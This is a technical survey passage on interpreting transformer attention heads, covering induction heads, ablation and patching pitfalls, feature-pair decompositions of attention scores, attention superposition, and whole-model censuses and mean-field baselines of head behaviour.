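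Later work suggests that these heads help models use long contexts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared them with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. With 9 per cent ablation, removing induction heads did more harm at later positions over 4,096 tokens, while the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off.

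### Testing a stated pattern

The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention maps to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. A hypothesis is easier to test if researchers specify in advance which cells should be bright. Doing so guards against picking a few texts that happen to fit, but even a perfect match doesn't show that the model uses the pattern.

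Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a further test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood trained two-layer models without feed-forward networks and replaced a head's scores with an idealised version. They then measured how much of the head's effect on the loss this preserved, counting removal of the head as zero. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65 per cent, and adding matches on the previous two tokens preserved another 10 per cent. The simple description of an induction head is therefore mostly right for these models, but about a quarter of the head's effect on the loss remains unexplained.

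### What ablation measures

Ablation shows whether a model's behaviour depends on a component under the test conditions. The result depends on what replaces the component, because setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts disturbs the model less. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* instead changes the attention scores, setting them to minus infinity or to their mean. If the mean is taken along each row, softmax turns the equal scores into equal weights, so the head still outputs the average of the values.

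Each head's output matrix spreads that head's contribution over all the coordinates of the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns against zeroing a head-sized slice after this matrix has been applied, because that removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads while keeping the attention patterns fixed. They ran the model once to save every attention matrix, then ran it again, reusing those matrices and setting one head's output to zero. Only effects that pass through the value vectors can change. This method suits an induction head, which copies a token into the output, but it would miss what a previous-token head contributes to the induction head's pattern.

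When removing a head has only a small effect, the result is hard to interpret because other heads can do the same job. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small models. Removing the top induction head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five heads it had identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8 per cent of a model's ability to copy random blocks. Removing a larger group that included those five eliminated nearly all of that ability, although the other heads in the group had almost no effect when removed individually.

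A large effect from ablating attention heads may only show that the model is sensitive to damage in that layer, so the effect should be compared with that of ablating random heads from the same layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chose five candidate heads on one set of examples and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five and another 1,000 sets from the same layers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) also matched its random heads by layer. Testing the model on an unrelated task can show whether the damage is specific, provided the model was good enough at that task for its performance to fall.

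Removing an earlier head can also show where a later head's attention pattern comes from. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed heads whose outputs carried information about the wider context. The induction heads then attended less accurately, so their pattern depended on more than a previous-token head.

### Removing one entry from a row

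Removing a single attention weight instead of a whole head still changes the entire row, because row normalisation rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose an induction head gives the matching token a weight of 0.6, the first token 0.3 and all the others 0.1 between them. If we set the matching token's score to minus infinity, the other weights become 2.5 times as large, so the first token gets 0.75 and the others share 0.25. Any change in the prediction could come from losing the match or from the extra weight on the other tokens.

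If the removed token had weight a and value v, and the head's output was r, the change in the output is

r_new − r = a/(1 − a) · (r − v)

Removing an entry with weight a and renormalising the row changes the head's output by a/(1 − a) times the difference between that output and the entry's value vector. The removal therefore has no effect if the two are equal, even if the weight is large. The factor is 1.5 for a weight of 0.6 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. Setting the weight to zero without renormalising avoids this amplification, but if the weight was 0.6, the row then sums to 0.4 and the output includes only 40 per cent of the value bias. Neither version isolates what the token contributed in the original row. It helps to run both, or to replace the token's value vector and keep the weights fixed.

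### Patching and new text

Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. For example, one prompt contains "Aunt Sally", the other contains "Aunt Mary", and both end in a second "Aunt". If inserting a head's output from the second prompt into the first changes the prediction from "Sally" to "Mary", that output carries enough information about the name to change the answer. Patching usually disturbs the model less than zeroing does, because the inserted vector comes from a normal run.

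Patching tests only what differs between the prompts. If both prompts have a name in the same place, patching can't show why the head attends to names at all. Patching values tests what the head moves, while patching queries or keys tests where it attends. Patching one key changes all the weights in every row that can attend to it.

Testing a description on new text shows whether it holds beyond the examples that suggested it. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, one head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens and also attended to the next matching word across English, French and German. Another head scored 0.94, and on lines that followed templates, such as a month and an animal, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. "Attends to the token after an exact match" correctly predicts what both heads do on random tokens,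 but it omits much of what they do on other text. No set of test texts can rule out that a head does something else on text outside the set.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

These tests can show that a head matters without showing why it attends to one token and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each attention score into smaller parts. Leaving out the scaling, the score is

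s_ij = x_i W x_jᵀ, where W = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Here x_i and x_j are the residual vectors at the query and key positions. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a residual vector as a sum of a few features, which are learned directions that often have a recognisable meaning. If each x is a sum of features, a bias and an error, multiplying out the brackets splits the score exactly into terms. Each main term pairs one query feature f with one key feature g:

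a_f(i) · a_g(j) · (u_f W u_gᵀ)

where a is the strength of a feature and u its direction. The remaining terms involve a bias or an error. The split is always exact because the error contains whatever the features miss, so it explains little if the error terms are large.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with a second "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two separate interactions contribute to the attention score in parallel. One depends on the exact token and matches a "Mary" feature on the query side with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. The other depends on a broader category and matches a feature for names of aunts and uncles on the query side with the same feature on the key side.

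In a simpler prompt, the model predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt". Removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from the key side in 3 to 10 per cent of the heads made the model predict generic aunt names. Freezing the patterns in all other heads produced the same effect with fewer than half as many heads changed. This suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally".

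Another example used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended more from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others attended more when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side reduced attention in the first group, increased it in the second and changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums.

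In a multiple-choice question, part of the attention score came from the query-side bias paired with a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Because this term adds to the correct answer's score whatever the query is, it is a column term like those that create vertical bands. The score had an extra term when the context called for an answer to a multiple-choice question. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the prediction.

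### Competition between keys

An exact account of a key's score is not enough to explain its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other keys in the row. Suppose two feature pairs contribute 3 and 2 to a key's score. If a competing key's score rises enough to halve the first key's weight, those contributions stay the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their method covers every position but doesn't automatically show which competing keys matter.

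Softmax also cancels some terms, such as a query feature paired with a key-side bias that is the same at every position. A ranking by size could still put such a term first, unless we centre each term by subtracting its mean along the row. We can explain why one key gets more attention than another by comparing their terms directly.

Kamath and colleagues didn't study how position affects the scores, although rotary encoding makes W depend on the two positions. They also couldn't trace how the model recognised 1945 as the correct answer to a question about the Second World War, because error terms obscured the inputs.

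### Fuzzy matches and several functions in one head

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's patterns and feature pairs on many texts instead of one chosen prompt. They calculate the induction score on ordinary text by counting attention to tokens that follow an exact repeat. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copied exact sequences, while those in middle layers also matched more loosely.

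One such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although there was no earlier "gleam" to match. The main feature pair linked a vowel sound at the end of a line with a line break after a similar sound. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only the matching was different. The induction score misses cases like this because it counts only exact token matches.

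Another head was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits 1776 into 1 and 776, and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head also links parts of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret". The query, key and output vectors for the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this is one head with three unrelated functions.

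The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The feature pairs on individual examples had seemed to cover every year, and the limit became clear when the head was tested on new text.

A third head was harder to describe. The 185 test sentences each listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the five was in a different country. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's token attended most to the foreign city. The head's query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's cities, with an average cosine of −0.47, and was nearly perpendicular to the keys of other cities.

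On a real text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so Zambia lowered the weight more than the typical substitution did, but many others also lowered it considerably. The word "a" was a poor label for its column, because the relevant information at that position had come from another token.

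### GPT-2's head L1H5

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 small (layer 1, head 5, both counted from 0) also gives low scores to close matches. It attends from "cat" to "dog" and from "red" to "blue", but not from "dog" to "dog". If the text contains no other word from the same category, the head attends to the BOS token, much like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

This description is precise enough to write down as a mask. For a shuffled list of colours, animals, numbers and moods, the mask M has a 1 wherever the head should attend and a 0 elsewhere. The test adds up the weight P_q that each query puts on the expected tokens, and averages the penalty:

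L = average of −log P_q, where P_q = Σ_k M_qk A_qk

A row with 0.9 of its weight in the right places adds a penalty of 0.11, and a row with 0.1 adds 2.30. L1H5 has a much lower penalty than GPT-2's other heads. The mask tests where the weight goes, so this result doesn't show what the model does with the head's output.

Replacing the position vectors or the first attention layer's outputs with their averages makes almost no difference to the head, but the token embeddings and the first feed-forward network are essential. One can therefore calculate the head's scores for any two tokens in the vocabulary, without an input text, from the sum of each token's embedding and the feed-forward network's output for it.

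How can a head favour similar tokens but not identical ones? Any query-key matrix W is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part. The skew-symmetric part always gives zero when a vector meets itself, and the symmetric part alone reproduces the head's behaviour. It has eigenvectors p_m with eigenvalues λ_m, so a token's score with itself is

Σ_m λ_m (p_m · x)²

Every squared term is positive or zero, so a negative eigenvalue can only lower this score. For a simple example, take one direction for the category, with eigenvalue 1, and another that distinguishes words within it, with eigenvalue −1. Let "cat" be (1, 0.5), "dog" (1, −0.5) and "red" (−1, 0.5). The steering test multiplies the negative eigenvalues by a factor α:

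| α | cat with cat | cat with dog | cat with red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The real head behaves similarly. As α falls from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, tokens' scores with themselves rise, while related words still score highly with each other.

Part of this result was certain in advance, because making a negative eigenvalue less negative can't lower any token's score with itself in any head. The informative part is that the categories survive. The test recalculated a table of scores outside the model, so it doesn't show how the attention weights in a real row or GPT-2's predictions would change.

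The number of negative eigenvalues counted for L1H5, 33 of 64, is also weak evidence, because negative eigenvalues are normal in attention heads. If a head's 64 query directions and 64 key directions are all independent, the symmetric part of W has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. L1H5 would be unusual if the tokens' vectors aligned more strongly with its negative directions than they do in other heads, which a comparison could test.

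### Attention spread over several heads

The functions described so far each belong to a single head, which may also have others. A function might instead be divided among several heads, none of which can be understood alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. One head can have several functions without attention superposition, because it writes a vector and can use separate directions for unrelated functions.

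In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse model to reproduce an attention layer using features that could each combine the patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took these preliminary results as moderate evidence for superposition. But features that combine heads are also more flexible, so they would probably have some advantage even without superposition.

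*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces attention layers with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at any token.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
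| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

If a head has a single output direction, its value at each token j is a number v_j, and its activation at token i is Σ_j A_ij v_j. Each term is the signed contribution of one earlier token, and value-weighted attention leaves out the sign.

The Lorsa heads had narrow functions. One in Pythia handled induction only for "you", and two original heads shared its work almost equally. For the sum 36 + 62 in Llama, three Lorsa heads responded to the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In an automated test of how easily a language model could describe them, Lorsa heads did better than sparse autoencoder features in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, with 15 ties.

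He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Lorsa units are spread over several original heads, but those heads may still be interpretable individually. Both heads behind the "you" unit are recognisable induction heads, so they may each contribute to the same function. Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

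The design also affects what Lorsa finds. An induction head that copies any token needs many output directions, so Lorsa has to split it into units for "you", surnames, abbreviations and so on. Luger and colleagues suggest that such a head may be easier to understand as one function. Groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share their queries and keys, because accuracy fell when He and colleagues made each head's queries and keys smaller instead. The heads in a group therefore have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they move.

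Lorsa thus does more to separate what attention moves than to explain why it attends where it does. It treats each layer separately, and most of its heads never become active. Luger and colleagues suggest trying such methods on a few early heads that people already understand. For the line-width head, a successful method should produce one unit each for line breaks, years and split words, and the three together should reproduce the original head's output.

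## Describing every head in a model

Researchers found previous-token heads, induction heads and most of the other heads in the earlier sections by looking for a particular pattern in each case. Such searches don't show how much of a model's attention these labels cover. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) applied a set of labels to all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 102,400 query positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

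### A census of Mistral-7B

For each head and query, Oskin categorised the attention weight on every key by the key's position relative to the query or by its type of token. The count leaves out sinks, which here include the BOS token, the first 64 positions of a passage, line breaks, and any key that took more than 5 per cent of the passage's attention. Together, these sinks received 59.8 per cent of all the weight, with a share of 84 per cent in layer 2 and between 35 and 39 per cent in layers 0 and 13.

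The table shows where the remaining weight went, pooled over all heads.

| Key | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The query's own token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens (articles, commas and so on) 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
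| Earlier copies of the current token, and the tokens before them | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, brackets and quotation marks | 5.8% |

Few heads fit a single label. The median head's best category held 23 per cent of its non-sink weight. If sinks took an average share of that head's attention, the category would hold about 9 per cent of the head's total attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

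These results depend on the categories. When Oskin merged them into four broad families, 191 heads were classified as almost purely local. Some keys, such as an earlier copy of the current token 200 positions back, fit two labels, so the shares depend on which label takes precedence. The definition of a sink also matters, because a content word that attracts enough attention is excluded from the count as a sink.

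### What distance alone would produce

A 2025 analysis of a Gemma 3 model found that average attention falls with distance roughly as a power law, with an R² of 0.933, where 1 is a perfect fit. In a power law, each doubling of the distance divides the weight by the same factor. In the simplest case, the weight is proportional to 1 divided by the distance. The table applies this rule to a row with 2,000 earlier tokens and compares the result with the census figures for each distance band, rescaled to sum to 100 per cent.

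| Tokens back | 1/distance | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 to 8 | 21% | 22% |
| 9 to 16 | 8% | 8% |
| 17 to 64 | 17% | 16% |
| 65 or more | 42% | 44% |

The comparison is rough, because the rows in the census vary in length and the rescaled figures omit sinks and the categories based on repetition or structure. Still, a smooth decline with distance would produce much the same pooled shares even if no head specialised in a particular distance. Distant content was the best category for 490 heads, but it covers far more positions than the previous token does.

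A more informative test is whether a head's choice of key helps to predict the next token. Oskin selected 16 "reader" heads on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. To test the heads, Oskin looked up the earlier copy of the current token that they attended to, and predicted whatever had followed it. Thirteen heads were selected both times, all in layers 15 to 22.

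Adding this rule to a simple word-based forecaster raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by 1.56 points in one direction and 1.60 in the other. Always choosing the latest copy added 0.59 and 0.74, and the best text-only rule added at most 0.96. The reader heads therefore select between copies better than simple text matching does. Similar rules for local attention added little, but local heads may gather information for later layers, which a copying rule can't measure. Oskin didn't remove the reader heads, so it is unclear how much Mistral depends on them.

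### Moving a sink's weight to recent tokens

In layers 0 and 8, Oskin took the weight that a head placed on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 keys, so each row still summed to one. This did more harm than setting the head's whole output to zero.

The likely explanation is that sink tokens have short value vectors. Moving a weight of 0.6 from a sink to recent tokens adds a large average of the recent tokens' values, which is not useful to later layers. Zeroing the head removes its useful output but adds nothing. The result supports the view that sinks let heads write very little, although it covers only two layers.

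### A model trained on pictures of attention

Oskin chose the census categories in advance. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, instead trained an image model to find recurring patterns. Their model is a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in the hidden parts of a picture.

Each picture shows one head's attention over 256 tokens and is cut into squares of 32 by 32 cells. The blank triangle above the diagonal is left out. A 24-layer encoder turns half of the remaining squares into vectors, and an 8-layer decoder reconstructs the other half. Katzy and colleagues trained a separate version for each of three StarCoder2 models, which generate program code. They trained each version on 72 million patterns that StarCoder2 produced on Java files when it predicted the missing code correctly. The attention weights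 had to be on a log scale, because a version trained on raw weights produced corrupted reconstructions.

They then tested each version on patterns from all three models. The table gives the reconstruction error in thousandths.

| Trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

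Transfer between the two smaller models gave an error 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of a version trained on the model being tested, and transfer involving the largest model gave an error 22 to 40 per cent higher. All three models belong to one family, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to unrelated models.

Good reconstruction shows that attention patterns are regular. For example, if part of a vertical band is visible, the autoencoder can continue it into the hidden squares. But it isn't given the tokens, so it can't learn why that column is bright. The log scale gives faint cells more influence on the error, although Zhu and colleagues found that small weights had little effect on a language model's predictions.

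Katzy and colleagues next used the encoder's vectors to cluster each head's patterns, using about 110,000 patterns per head from 11 tasks. The clusters included diagonals, vertical lines and a square-like pattern that they hadn't seen described before and that didn't appear on random tokens. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters, while some in the larger models had many. A head with several clusters may have several functions, like the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But similar squares at different scales, for instance, ended up in different clusters, so we can't count a head's functions by counting its clusters.

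The clusters also helped somewhat to predict whether StarCoder2's next prediction would be right. A classifier given only the cluster of each head's pattern was correct 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task. StarCoder2 was right in half the examples, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The classifier was most accurate on whether StarCoder2 had correctly predicted the end of a line.

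Katzy and colleagues then set the outputs of the heads that most influenced the classifier to zero. On the end-of-line task, this gave the 15-billion-parameter model a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, or 13.6 per cent. The model had originally got half of the 2,000 wrong, which left more room for improvement than in normal use. Suppose the change fixed 300 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and broke 29 of the 1,000 right ones. In a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same rates would add only about 4 correct predictions per 1,000.

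Removing heads improved accuracy whether the classifier had associated them with correct or incorrect predictions. Removing too many of either kind made every correct prediction wrong, while removing random heads caused a more gradual decline. The classifier therefore finds influential heads, but its scores can't be used to tell whether a head helps or harms accuracy.

### A head's average attention as a baseline

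Another way to describe every head is to calculate what it usually does and look for departures from that baseline. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) builds the baseline from token types. A type is an entry in the vocabulary, so every "the" has the same type.

For a query of type s, they add up the attention to all tokens of type t in the text, then average this total over every place in a large corpus where s is the query. The result, P_st, is the head's mean field. Each row of P sums to one because it is an average of rows that do. The head's average output for type s is then approximately

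ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st · f(c_t)

where c_t is the average vector of type t in that layer and f(c_t) is what the head would write if it gave that vector all its attention. This assumes that the weight a token receives is unrelated to the value it carries in a particular text, and that applying f to an average vector gives nearly the same result as averaging f over the separate vectors.

To predict attention in one text, Adler and colleagues start with W_st, the average attention to t when t is present. They rescale these averages over the types in the text:

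Â_st = W_st / Σ_u W_su

If the averages for three types are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Adding a type with an average of 0.6 halves all three predicted weights. The baseline therefore accounts for some of the competition that row normalisation creates, so a weight that falls because another token is present needn't count as a departure from the baseline.

The predicted output is the sum of each predicted weight times the type's average value vector. The departure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this vector and the head's actual output. The departure can come from unusual attention weights or from tokens whose vectors contain unusual information in that text.

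The baseline ignores word order, so a departure from it can reflect position as well as anything the model has computed from the context. A positional kernel is in some ways the opposite, because it keeps position and ignores which tokens are present.

### Predicting average vectors through the layers

Adler and colleagues used the mean field to predict how each type's average vector changes through a model. They started with the token embeddings, added each head's predicted output, applied the layer's feed-forward network to the result, and repeated this for every layer. Once they had the mean fields, the calculation needed no text. It covered the 1,000 most common types, which make up about two thirds of the corpus.

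The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and measured vectors, after subtracting the mean over types.

| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Each type processed without other words | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| How often words occur near each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| The same average row for every query type | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |

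The mean field was best in all three models, but much of the match in GPT-2 doesn't depend on attention to other words, since processing each type alone gives 0.797. The low co-occurrence figure for Qwen comes from a numerical instability. Predictions were less accurate for two Llama models, mainly because applying a feed-forward network to an average vector was a poor approximation there. Their predicted attention outputs were about as accurate as those in the other models.

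A description can predict these averages well and still be wrong about individual texts. For example, a previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on one token, while the mean field spreads the weight over every type in the text. But averaged over many texts, the head's output reflects which words usually come before the query, and the mean field captures this.

### Heads that depart from the baseline

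Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by comparing each head's average output for a query type with the average mean-field prediction. Previous-token heads and heads that attend to copies of the current token scored low. The twenty highest-scoring heads included three induction heads and five "name movers", which other researchers had found copying names in a sentence-completion task. But the top three heads carried information about position, so a high score alone doesn't show that a head learns from context. Three of the twenty had no clear function.

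Adler and colleagues also tested whether heads' departures from their mean fields can change a model's behaviour. They gave Gemma-2 2B prompts with examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and calculated each head's departure. They then added the departures of ten heads while the model processed a prompt without examples, and checked whether it performed the task. They compared this with an established method that finds heads by patching their outputs.

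| Task | Departures from the mean field | Patching method |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 76% | 57% |
| Capitals | 1% | 91% |
| Past tense | 93% | 47% |
| Languages of countries | 37% | 27% |
| Currencies | 0% | 7% |
| English to French | 26% | 0% |

The two methods average 39 and 38 per cent, but they succeed on different tasks. The size of a departure can therefore identify heads that carry a task, though not reliably. For capitals, the heads selected this way hardly transferred the task.

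### Replacing attention and measuring the loss

A description that gets patterns or average vectors right may still omit something the model needs to predict text. Adler and colleagues therefore replaced every head's output in three Pythia models with the mean-field prediction for the text, wherever the query was one of the 1,000 common types. They did this at 19 points in training.

For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, while the models' own loss fell by more than three nats. The replacement's effect began to grow around step 128 and increased sharply as induction heads formed, which happened at about the same stage in models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The effect was still growing late in training.

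The mean field matched early in training because the heads were still spreading their attention almost evenly, so ignoring word order did no harm. At the start, a typical head's average attention varied between types by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with more than 20 at the end, and these averages barely changed before step 128. The early match therefore doesn't show that the mean field captured sophisticated attention. Preserving the loss also doesn't prove that a description has the right weights, because different attention rows can produce the same output.

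In trained models, the replacement was much more harmful. The next table compares it with shuffling the context. Loss changes are in nats.

| Model and prompt | Departure from mean field | Loss change, attention replaced | Loss change, context shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated random tokens | 0.46 | +9.19 | +7.09 |
| GPT-2, examples of a task | 0.37 | +9.90 | +5.86 |
| GPT-2, ordinary text | 0.29 | +2.36 | +2.53 |
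| GPT-2, random tokens | 0.29 | −0.82 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2 2B, repeated random tokens | 0.54 | +14.01 | +5.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B, examples of a task | 0.50 | +18.02 | +6.33 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ordinary text | 0.47 | +2.36 | +2.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B, random tokens | 0.41 | +2.00 | +0.21 |

Both models depart most from the mean field when the answer depends on the context. But GPT-2's average departure is the same on ordinary text and random tokens, even though only ordinary text has a useful order. Adler and colleagues attribute this to random tokens being unlike the corpus used to compute the averages. In Gemma, replacing attention on random tokens raises the loss by 2.00 nats, while shuffling the tokens raises it by only 0.21, so some of the increase comes from the replacement itself rather than from losing useful context.

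Short programs can also replace attention heads. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, 2026) used fewer than 1,000 generated programs to reproduce attention patterns in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. On a collection of simple stories, the median overlap was as high as 70 per cent, measured as the area two patterns share divided by the total area they cover together. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, and the models kept their performance on several question-answering tests.

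A 16 per cent rise in perplexity adds about 0.15 nats to the loss, far less than the 2.36 nats that the mean field added on ordinary text. However, the mean-field test replaced every head, while Hayes replaced only a quarter of them. A small rise could mean that the programs describe their heads well or that the model's performance depends little on those heads. Removing the same heads, or giving them uniform attention, would help distinguish the two explanations. Redwood's test of idealised induction heads included such a comparison.
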